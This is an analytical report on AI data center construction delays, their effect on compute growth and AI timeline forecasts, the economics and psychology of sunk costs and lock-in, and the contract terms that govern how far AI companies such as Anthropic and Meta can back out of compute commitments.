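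Larsen and Dean, who work at the AI Futures Project and want labs to slow down, estimate that limiting research on more capable models to 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their example, this research starts at 64% of compute, so the limit would cut its share by more than a factor of four. A six-month slip in new campuses would reduce a lab's compute by at most a factor of about 1.8, if its total grows as fast as the single-site record. By their estimate, that would delay an intelligence explosion by much less than a year. The estimate is rough, but a delay of the full six months looks unlikely.

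Some algorithms also work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a new design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A lab that had to wait for a campus to do the larger run would also have to wait for most of the design's benefit.

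Davidson asks whether AI could improve its own software ever faster without more chips. He thinks scale-dependent algorithms make this only slightly less likely, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of their training runs doesn't change much in that time. His argument depends on this guess about how companies measure progress, so he asks them to publish the data.

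### Effects on AI timelines

The AI Futures Project's model estimates how much "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) AI needs to replace human programmers, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Slower growth in training compute therefore pushes back the forecast date for that milestone unless algorithms improve faster.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in their group's original scenario. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. These figures already reflect any construction delays in that period, so a forecaster who adopts the slower pace and then subtracts those delays would count them twice. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute to slow further, which justifies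 a correction because it is a change from the past.

By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had become much more worried about rapid progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and from this Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They now think that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

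If they are right, campuses due in 2028 or later will open too late to affect the date. The largest site may not grow much before the second half of 2027, so the labs would have to reach the milestone mostly with the sites they have now, plus smaller ones that open during the year. Construction delays matter much more to a forecast that puts the same milestone in 2030, because several generations of campuses would have to open first.

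Revised estimates of how much AI speeds up research have changed these forecasts more than construction delays plausibly could. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) moved the expected date of fully automated coding back by about three to five years, largely because of a lower estimate of that speedup. The November 2026 update raised the estimate and moved the date earlier. A six-month delay to a campus would probably change the dates by a few months at most.

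### Correcting a forecast

A forecaster can combine these points in five steps:

1. Find out whether the forecast starts from promised dates or delivered capacity. Leave a trend in delivered capacity alone unless delays are getting longer or shorter, and then correct only for the change.
2. For a list of sites, remove the ones that have no realistic source of power. Apply the expected delay to the time that remained when somebody made the list, not to the whole construction period. Reference class forecasting can provide the percentage.
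3. For a total across the industry, add capacity for projects missing from the list. In SynMax's check of older forecasts, they almost made up for the late ones. A missing site is less likely to be the world's largest, because a gigawatt campus is hard to overlook.
4. Estimate how much of the capacity one lab can use, including its other sites and the share it needs for customers.
5. Compare that with the planned training run. If the run still fits, expect the delay to affect experiments and customers more than the size of the model.

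Epoch AI's June 2026 list of future sites had QTS Cedar Rapids, a campus in Iowa, reaching 3.5 million H100-equivalents on November 15, 2027, about 17 months after publication. A 34% delay would add almost six months and move the date to May 2028. With the same percentage delay, Goodnight would reach 2 million in March 2028 instead of October 2027. If no other site passed Colossus 2 first, the record for a single site would stay near Colossus 2's 1.5 million until March 2028. With a 68% delay, Cedar Rapids would reach its planned size in November 2028.

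In November 2025, Epoch AI extended the trend in training runs and found that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A single site could hold that run from mid-November 2027 on the original list, almost exactly on time, but not until May 2028 on the corrected list. To start on time, a lab would then have to connect several campuses. If it couldn't, it might begin with fewer chips and train for longer.

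## How money already spent keeps projects going

A company may keep building a data center campus even after it turns out to be much too expensive. Once the company has spent enough, finishing may lose less money than abandoning the project. Executives may also be reluctant to give up on a project they chose themselves, even when stopping would save money.

### The continue-or-stop rule

A sunk cost is spending that can't be recovered. Because stopping a project doesn't bring the money back, the amount already spent shouldn't affect the decision to continue. The owner of a half-built project should continue if the finished project's value exceeds the remaining cost.

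Suppose a company expects a campus to be worth $50 billion and estimates that it will cost $44 billion. The true cost is $60 billion, but the company discovers this only after spending $14 billion. It can now pay another $46 billion for a campus worth $50 billion, so it should finish. The company should not have started, because it will lose $10 billion on the whole project, but stopping now would lose the full $14 billion.

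The right decision depends on when the company discovers the error:

| Already spent | Remaining cost | Loss if it finishes | Loss if it stops | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $55 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | Stop |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Either |
| $14 billion | $46 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion | Finish |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | Finish |

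Lock-in is a state in which earlier commitments make changing course too costly or too difficult, even if the project was a mistake. It can happen when everyone is rational about sunk costs. A low estimate gets the project started, whether it was low because of optimism, deceit or selection, and the early spending then makes the project worth finishing.

A promoter can also exploit lock-in. In this example, the promoter has to hide the true cost only until the company has spent $10 billion. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) quotes a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed. Once the steel and concrete were in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but it may not be, since finishing a half-built plant costs less than building a new one.

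The rule must also account for any money the owner could recover by stopping. Finishing the $60 billion campus would leave the company $4 billion better off than abandoning it and recovering nothing. If the company could sell the land and equipment for $5 billion, it should stop.

The estimate of the remaining cost may also be too low. An overrun of 9% on the last $46 billion would wipe out the gain from finishing. If the company continues, spends another $20 billion, and then learns that it still needs $40 billion instead of $26 billion, finishing is again the right choice, because $40 billion is less than the $50 billion the finished campus is worth. But the campus will cost $74 billion in total and lose $24 billion, much more than the company would have lost by stopping at the first bad news. To avoid this, the company should use reference class forecasting on the revised estimate too,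 comparing it with past projects at the same stage.

### Experiments on sunk costs

Money already spent sometimes leads people to continue when they should stop. Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another, and that they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. The trips were on the same weekend and neither ticket was refundable. More than half (33) chose the $100 trip.

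In their best-known experiment, they randomly charged people $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8 for a season ticket to a university theater. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly. This is decent evidence that people care about what they paid, at least for a few months, but each group had fewer than 20 people and the result was only just significant.

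Another experiment is closer to a construction project. Students imagined running an airline that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect. A rival then began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million. In a different group, only 10 of 60 agreed to spend $1 million on such a plane from scratch.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group would end up with a $10 million plane and the second with a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a $10 million plane, and again 10 out of 60 agreed. But those students would have had to spend ten times as much as the students finishing a plane, so no version kept both the plane and the remaining cost the same. Even so, it is hard to see why 85% of students would finish a plane worse than its rival.

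Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. A further loss hurts less when someone has already lost a lot. A certain loss feels especially bad, and stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some hope of avoiding it. People also dislike appearing wasteful. Arkes tested this in three studies in 1996, and *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* later replicated two of them.

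*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results on the effect. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations overall and 0.44 for decisions about whether to continue a project. If responses follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.44 means the average person with a sunk cost is keener to continue than about 67% of people without one. Familiarity with economics didn't significantly reduce the effect. However, most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, and very few tested experienced decision-makers who weren't students.

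Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that people who had made a larger initial investment were less likely to continue when their decisions had financial consequences. The usual bias toward continuing appeared when they answered hypothetical questions. Losing money may have made them more cautious about risking more. It is therefore unclear whether people who say they would finish a bad project would actually pay for it.

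### Staw's escalation experiment

The psychologist Barry Staw suggested in 1976 that people keep investing in a failing project partly to justify having chosen it. He asked business students to act as the financial head of a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would receive an extra $10 million, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, which showed either the chosen line or the other one doing better, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students gave much more to a failing line if they had chosen it themselves.

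This result has not held up well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the experiment with 365 people (Economics and Business Review, 2021) and found no sign of escalation. Participants gave more money to the line that was doing better, whoever had chosen it. Staw had also asked students to justify their first choice in writing, a step the replication left out. If escalation comes from a need to justify oneself, this omission may have weakened it.

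The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's catalog of replications also lists a 2022 attempt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility may therefore matter only in some circumstances.

Simonson and Staw suggested in 1992 that making people accountable for how they reach a decision would reduce escalation, but the only replication in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* failed.

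### Sunk costs in real companies

The best evidence on executives comes from mergers. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) studied American companies that had agreed to buy another business with a fixed number of their own shares. If the stock market rose between the agreement and the closing date, the buyer paid more, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the business. Guenzel then checked how often companies later sold or spun off what they had bought.

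He found that buyers at the 75th percentile of these price changes were 8–9% less likely to divest the business later than buyers at the 25th percentile. Market movements after the closing date, which didn't change the price, had no such effect, so it's unlikely that rising markets themselves made buyers more inclined to keep their businesses.

The effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who had made the deal stepped down. This fits Staw's idea that people stick with their own choices, although his experiment is hard to replicate. But the 8–9% reduction is modest, and the median acquisition cost $99 million, far less than an AI campus. Keeping a business is also different from spending billions more on an unfinished project.

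Executives may also have personal reasons to continue. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people, in which participants trusted decision-makers more if they stuck with a failing course of action. A chief executive who wants to look reliable could therefore gain from finishing a project even if the company loses. More rational executives wouldn't solve this problem, because their interests would still differ from the company's.

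### Lock-in before construction

Lock-in can begin before construction starts. In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) examined two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line from Rotterdam toward Germany and the HSL-South high-speed line toward Belgium. Parliament formally approved both in 1996, but Cantarelli and colleagues argue that the real decision came in 1992, when the government began a national planning procedure for each line and could no longer easily withdraw.

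| Railway | Final cost | Overrun from the 1992 estimate | Overrun from the 1996 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | €4.7 billion | 65% | 13% |
| HSL-South | €7.2 billion | 404% | 110% |

By these figures, the estimate for HSL-South more than doubled between 1992 and 1996, and Parliament still approved the project. Some of the increase may have come from design changes.

The government had spent little on construction by 1992, but it had made promises and ruled out alternatives. It signed an agreement with Germany about connecting the Betuweroute before it had properly studied other options, such as carrying more freight by river. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the cabinet had started the planning procedure partly to make the decision harder to reverse. For HSL-South, ministers insisted on a design speed of 300 km/h, which limited the possible routes. According to Cantarelli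 and colleagues, none of the arguments for that speed proved accurate.

Lock-in continued after the formal approval. The government had assumed that private investors would help pay for the Betuweroute, and some politicians had supported the line only on that condition. By the time it was clear that investors wouldn't contribute, the government no longer considered abandoning the project.

Two well-documented railways can't show how common this is. Cantarelli and colleagues didn't compare them with projects that governments dropped, some of which may have had just as many early agreements and rejected alternatives. Dating the point of no return to 1992 is also a judgment made with hindsight. Still, the cases are good evidence that a formal vote can come too late to be a real choice.

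### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, continued for years despite bad news but still failed. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), announced it in the mid-1960s. LIPA, the public authority that later took over the site, puts the original estimate at $65 million, while *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) gives $75 million. In 1977 LILCO postponed the opening until 1980, and by then the estimate had passed $1 billion, according to News 12, a local television channel.

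In March 1979, a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania turned many people against nuclear power and led federal regulators to change their standards. Newsday reports that about 15,000 people protested outside the Shoreham nuclear plant that June, and that people blamed the plant's delays on causes ranging from poor management to sabotage by workers. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that it could not safely evacuate residents after a serious accident. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) still finished building the plant in 1984.

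The Shoreham nuclear plant never sold any electricity. In May 1988 LILCO agreed to give it to the state for $1, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. LILCO put the cost of construction at $5.6 billion, and decommissioning, closure and property costs at another $965 million, according to a later audit by the New York State Comptroller. The construction cost was at least 75 times the original estimate. General inflation and a decision to enlarge the plant explain only a small part of the increase.

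LILCO gave up the plant even though it had paid for almost all of it by 1984. The continue-or-stop rule seemed to favor opening it, since the remaining cost was small compared with what a working plant should have been worth. But the plant was worth little to LILCO if it couldn't operate, and local opposition had made that a serious risk. In return for giving up the plant, the state let LILCO remain a private company, after threatening to take it over. It also let LILCO raise its rates by 5% in each of the next three years, so much of the loss fell on its customers.

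Ross and Staw chose Shoreham because almost all earlier research on escalation was about individuals rather than organizations. Shoreham's history doesn't prove LILCO was irrational. If each new estimate of the remaining cost was too low, finishing could have looked sensible every year. LILCO may also have expected its customers to pay most of the bill, which would have weakened its reasons to stop.

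### Other canceled reactors

American utilities have stopped projects after spending billions on them, although the nuclear executive said nobody would. Shoreham was already complete, but utilities have also abandoned reactors midway. The owners of Marble Hill in Indiana gave up in 1984 after spending about $2.5 billion. That same year, the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio decided to convert it to burn coal when it was supposedly 97% complete. Making it acceptable to nuclear regulators would have cost far more than that figure implied, and converting it let them reuse part of what they had built.

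Large sunk costs evidently didn't determine whether two more recent nuclear projects continued. In 2017 the contractor Westinghouse went bankrupt while building two reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina and two of the same design at Vogtle in Georgia. Summer's owners had spent about $9 billion, but the bankruptcy left them responsible for the rising cost of the remaining work, and they stopped. Vogtle's owners continued and opened both reactors by 2024, at a total cost of more than $30 billion.

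These cases show that owners sometimes do stop a project, but not how often. Stopping is probably much easier before construction begins, since developers of American data centers have abandoned about a third of their projects during planning.

### The value of waiting

A company that is unsure whether to build may be able to wait, a choice at the center of the theory of investment developed by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. If the company can't get its money back after building and expects to learn more later, it should build now only if it expects more than a small profit, because building now gives up the chance to learn first.

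Suppose a campus costs $44 billion and has an equal chance of being worth $70 billion or $30 billion, depending on demand for AI. Its average value is $50 billion, so building now earns $6 billion on average. If the company could find out how strong demand is by waiting a year, it would build only if demand was strong. It would then have a 50% chance of earning $26 billion, or $13 billion on average. Waiting is the better choice unless the delay costs more than the $7 billion difference.

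Here, the company should wait if the delay would reduce the campus's value in the good case by less than $14 billion. Catherine Hunt Ryan estimates a year of lost revenue at about $10.6 billion, which isn't enough to justify building early.

A race can make building now the better choice. If a rival builds first and wins the best customers, a campus that opens a year late might be worth only $50 billion in the good case instead of $70 billion. Waiting would then earn just $3 billion on average, less than building now. But fear of losing a race is enough to make a company rush, even if the fear is exaggerated. If the late campus would really be worth $65 billion in the good case, waiting would earn $10.5 billion on average, $4.5 billion more than building now. Two rivals may also both build early when both would rather wait, because neither can trust the other to hold back.

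The same reasoning applies to an unfinished project. Once the company has spent $14 billion on the campus whose true cost is $60 billion, finishing at once gains it an average of $4 billion. If it could pause for a year and finish only if demand was strong, it would gain an average of $12 billion, minus the cost of the pause. Loan interest, idle crews and lost revenue could easily use up the $8 billion difference, but the company should at least consider pausing.

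Uncertainty can also justify continuing a project that looks unprofitable. Suppose the campus will cost another $46 billion to finish and will then be worth either $70 billion or $20 billion, with equal probability. Finishing it regardless would lose $1 billion on average. But if spending the first $5 billion reveals what the campus will be worth, the company can stop in the bad case, and continuing for now gains $9.5 billion on average. An outsider might think the company was continuing only because of the money it had already spent.

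### Which pressures apply to AI companies

The arithmetic of sunk costs applies to AI companies too, but a data center campus probably locks its owner in less than a dam does, because most of the money goes into hardware. If the company can still cancel its chip orders when the buildings are ready, it can stop before spending most of the money. It may also be able to move or sell the chips, whereas a half-built dam is almost worthless. Contracts with suppliers and landlords can remove much of this freedom.

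A finished campus may create a different kind of lock-in, because its buildings outlast several generations of chips. At Epoch AI's typical prices, a new generation of chips would have to be worth more than $44 billion to justify building a new campus, but only a little over $30 billion to justify refilling an old one, if the old power and cooling systems still suited the new chips. Companies that overbuild could therefore keep buying chips that aren't worth enough to justify a new campus.

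The psychological evidence is mixed for the hyperscalers. Guenzel found that sunk costs had a stronger effect at companies with plenty of money but a weaker one at larger companies, and the hyperscalers are both rich and large. Meta's founder still runs the company, so a change of leadership is less likely to prompt it to reconsider its campuses. Executives who have publicly promised record-setting campuses may also worry that scaling back would make them look unreliable.

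AI builders may lock themselves into a site or design early, as the Dutch government did with its railways. But they can sometimes still change the design late, as Project Jupiter did when it switched from turbines to fuel cells. Fear of falling behind rivals probably affects AI companies more than railways or power utilities, and it could lead AI companies to build before they know how much demand there will be.

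There is little direct evidence on whether money already spent keeps AI data center projects going. A company that finishes an expensive campus may be falling for the sunk-cost fallacy, or it may have correctly judged that the campus is worth more than the remaining cost. Outsiders rarely know the company's estimates of either figure. A study like Guenzel's could help distinguish these explanations. Chip and memory prices often change for reasons unrelated to a particular campus, so researchers could check whether companies that happened to pay more for similar hardware keep it running longer.

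## How far AI companies can back out of their commitments

A company may still owe money for computing it no longer wants. In November 2026, while preparing to list its shares, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). How much of such commitments a company can avoid paying depends on how far each project has advanced and on the terms of its contracts.

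### What leaving costs at each stage

The table shows what a company could lose by leaving a gigawatt campus that would cost $44 billion, with $30 billion of that for hardware:

| Stage | Cost of leaving | Who usually pays | What somebody else could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land option | The option fee | Developer | The site and any permits |
| Grid deposit | About $40 million | Whoever signed with the utility | The grid connection, if the utility allows a transfer |
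| Equipment order | $200–300 million for on-site generators | Buyer | The generators or the place in the queue |
| Lease | Remaining rent, or a payment for ending early | Tenant | The building |
| Construction | Up to $14 billion, minus the sale price | Owner, or a tenant that gave a guarantee | The shell, power and cooling |
| Installed chips | Up to $30 billion, minus the sale price | Chip owner, its lenders or a guarantor | The chips, or time on them |

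The grid figure is based on the terms Texas proposed in March 2026, and the equipment figure is based on an assumed 10–15% deposit on $2 billion of generators. With a land option, a developer pays a fee for the right to buy a site later at an agreed price, and loses only that fee if it drops the site.

Most announced projects are still in the cheap stages before construction. Of 583 data center projects announced in 2025, 526 had not reached construction by June 2026, according to a MEED article that used a database sold by GlobalData, the author's employer.

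A company can also put off buying hardware, the most expensive step. Amazon's managers have said that it buys servers and network equipment only "a few months" before a data center opens (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). If Amazon backed out a year before the opening, it could avoid most of the spending on hardware. A company that had ordered its chips years ahead would find it harder to back out.

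A site with power should be easy to transfer to another company at the moment, because electricity is scarce. Morgan Stanley expects American developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run all the chips sold in that period. Old chips are harder to resell, because the shortage gives operators a reason to replace them with newer ones that do more computation per watt. A company leaving a finished campus would therefore probably recover a larger share of what it paid for the building than of what it paid for the chips.

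If an AI company backs out of a commitment, the loss may fall on a company that never uses the campus. One financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were worthless, Broadcom could owe up to $29 billion and the lenders could lose the rest.

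### Anthropic's minimum payments and ways out

A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for a minimum amount whether or not it uses that much. Anthropic has promised at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies on such terms, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, a newsletter's reading of the filing:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Terms |
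|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or drop any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

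If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion.

About $213.8 billion (24%) of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments comes with termination rights or takes effect only if certain conditions are met, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). These conditions include a partner raising the money, a facility being ready and regulators giving approval. About half of the $895.4 billion falls due after 2030, so Anthropic would have time to renegotiate or find another user for the capacity.

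Most of these exits depend on another party failing to deliver. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the computing power of a 460 MW building that Nscale, a British AI cloud company, plans in West Virginia. Nscale could receive up to about $44.6 billion, but the payments depend on delivery and service availability, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Anthropic, Nscale Talks on Second Computing Deal* (2026).

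Nscale has said it doesn't yet have the money to build or equip the site. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* that Anthropic can withdraw if the financing isn't ready by a set deadline. Anthropic may also be able to leave "without liability" if Nscale delivers late, and supply-chain delays would give Nscale only limited relief, according to Bryant. But if Nscale raises the money and finishes on time, these clauses won't let Anthropic withdraw, even if it no longer wants the computing power.

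A construction delay can therefore let a tenant out of its lease. Large projects often open late, which would give AI labs more chances to reconsider, but only under contracts with this kind of deadline. Under other contracts, the tenant pays for the delay. Oracle has sent a force majeure notice at Project Jupiter and may be able to defer rent, but it still appears to owe some payments to the project's financiers.

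Anthropic has much less freedom to back out than its customers, many of whom can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, about 1% of what it has promised to spend.

Anthropic's current sales are large enough that it could plausibly make the near-term payments. About $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027, roughly four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. It also had almost $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Payments then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so Anthropic needs its sales to keep growing.

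### Hyperion's four-year lease

Meta's contract for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana looks easy to leave. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture will spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, according to Meta (2025). That sum doesn't cover the chips.

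Meta will rent the whole campus for four years at a time, whereas leases of this kind usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Rent starts on June 1, 2029, and five successive terms would take Meta to 2049, according to *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, from the finance newsletter High Yield Harry. Meta's first chance to leave is therefore in mid-2033.

Until then, Meta carries most of the construction risk. High Yield Harry reports that Meta can't end the lease while the campus is under construction, must pay the full rent even if the buildings are late, and must cover any cost above 105% of the budget. If a $27 billion budget overran by 20%, Meta would pay about $4 billion of the extra $5.4 billion. An investor's blog post, findvalue23's *Study*, adds that credits would gradually repay Meta for the rent it paid on late buildings.

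After 2033, a residual value guarantee makes leaving expensive. In such a guarantee, the tenant promises the owner that the property will keep at least a certain value. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than that, Meta has to make up the difference, up to a cap:

payment = the smaller of the cap and (guaranteed value − market value)

Meta pays nothing if the market value is higher than the guaranteed value. The company hasn't published the cap or the guaranteed values, but according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a set of anonymous notes on the deal, the guarantee stays above the venture's remaining debt. That debt began at $27.3 billion, with an interest rate of 6.58%.

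A rough calculation shows what leaving might cost. It assumes that the venture repays the debt in equal yearly installments over the 20 years of the lease, that the guaranteed value equals the remaining debt, and that the cap is too high to matter:

| Meta leaves in | Remaining debt | Payment if the campus is worth $20 billion | Payment if it is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $14.2 billion |
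| 2037 | $20.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2041 | $15.1 billion | $0 | $5.1 billion |
| 2045 | $8.5 billion | $0 | $0 |

Leaving costs Meta little if another company wants the campus, but a lot if nobody does. Under these assumptions, Meta pays off the debt through rent if it stays, or through the guarantee if it leaves and the campus has lost its value. Like an owner deciding whether to sell, it should leave only if someone else would put the campus to better use. The four-year lease gives Meta flexibility about where it runs its computers, but little protection if demand for AI collapses.

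Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that Meta's guarantee started a bidding war among lenders to finance the project. At the end of 2025, Meta put its maximum possible loss from the venture at $45.95 billion, including its investment, rent and future funding, according to Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs*. This worst-case figure is far more than four years of rent.

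Meta also pays extra for this arrangement. Its own long-term bonds yielded about 5.44%, 1.14 percentage points less than the venture's debt. findvalue23 estimates the extra cost at $6.5 billion, but assumes none of the debt is repaid before 2049. With gradual repayment and the exact difference in rates, the figure is closer to $5 billion.

Only part of that goes toward flexibility, because the arrangement also keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. IFR reports in *Hyperion irony* (2026) that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, which means it required especially difficult judgment.

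Other electricity customers might have to pay for some of the new power infrastructure for Hyperion if Meta left in 2033 and its contract with the utility didn't cover the remaining cost. Supplying the data center requires more than $3 billion of this infrastructure, and the public doesn't know how much of that Meta will pay, according to AP News' *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions* (2025).

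### The price of short contracts

Companies can avoid long commitments by renting compute for shorter periods, but they usually pay more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its total compute and infrastructure bill. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a $974 million profit the quarter before. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

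Anthropic didn't say how much more its short-term contracts cost than long-term ones. If the short-term price was at least 13% higher, paying the long-term price would have eliminated the loss. But the loss would also have been eliminated without a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

The higher price reflects the scarcity of computing power in 2026 as well as the flexibility of the contracts. A lab that needed chips immediately had to pay whatever their owners asked. SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centers, was charging rates that Bryant describes as "astronomical". Some of the extra cost would probably disappear if supply caught up with demand, even for equally short contracts.

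According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic agreed in one of its deals with SpaceX to pay $1.25 billion a month for the use of computers until May 2029, or up to $45 billion, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice. Because of that clause, Anthropic was firmly committed to less than $4 billion at any time. SpaceX could also use the clause to take the computers back, so Anthropic couldn't rely on having them in 2029.

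A lab that expects to need the capacity for years has good reason to sign a long contract. Suppose a five-year contract costs $100 million a year and short-term rental costs 30% more. Over five years, the lab would pay $500 million under the contract or $650 million for short-term rental. Short-term rental would be cheaper on average only if the lab had more than about a 29% chance of needing no capacity after the first year.

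Anthropic seems to have chosen lower costs over flexibility. It plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centers open. This should improve its profits if demand keeps growing but will make it harder to cut back if demand falls.

### Sites that changed hands and plans that stopped

Companies have already left several sites, often with little effect on the amount of capacity under construction. OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, then decided in early 2026 to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site and is working with the same developer, Crusoe. If OpenAI builds its 900 MW elsewhere, its withdrawal from the expansion will have increased total capacity, unless Microsoft would otherwise have used another site.

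A year earlier, Microsoft had been the one giving up capacity in such transfers. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had abandoned about 2 GW of planned data centers in the United States and Europe, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. The withdrawals were a poor guide to later spending by the industry and by Microsoft itself, although some investors saw them at the time as a sign that demand for AI was weakening.

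A finished site can change users too. xAI built Colossus 1 for its own models, and Anthropic now uses it, according to Epoch AI's data on the largest AI data centers.

An investor's departure may matter even less. In December 2025 Oracle confirmed that Blue Owl would not put equity into its Michigan data center. The news hurt Oracle's share price, but the project largely went ahead as expected, as Bloomberg reported in *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025).

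Other plans have stopped without an obvious replacement. MEED reported in June 2026 that the Stargate group had halted planned data centers in the UK and Norway. These halts are better evidence of a real cut than the change at Abilene, but MEED gives no reasons for them, and the group could restart the plans or move the spending elsewhere. In Kenya, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 delayed a $1 billion project after they and the government failed to agree on guaranteed payments for the project's capacity. The companies may build a smaller one.

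Anthropic had not left its Nscale contract by the end of October 2026, and it didn't seem eager to. The two companies were discussing a second $45 billion deal for another building on the same campus. Nvidia, which has invested in Nscale, was negotiating a residual value guarantee for the first building. According to Dina, if Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take control of the campus while helping to sell it and replace the tenant.

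If Anthropic left, another company might want the site. Microsoft had sought the West Virginia site before Anthropic took it, according to ServerNews' *Anthropic заплатит Nscale $45 млрд за аренду облачных ИИ-мощностей* (2026). But failed financing would be a problem for any tenant, so an exit for that reason is more likely to reduce total capacity than one caused by a change of plans. Anthropic's exit would also put Nscale in serious trouble, because the deal makes up more than 40% of its $103 billion in contracted revenue.

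### When the whole industry cuts back

One AI company can leave a site much more easily than all AI companies can build less. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on an unfinished campus. If it sells while rivals are short of space, it might get $9 billion and lose $1 billion. If every company is trying to sell, it might get $2 billion and lose $8 billion. What one company would lose by leaving is therefore a poor guide to what an industry-wide cut would cost.

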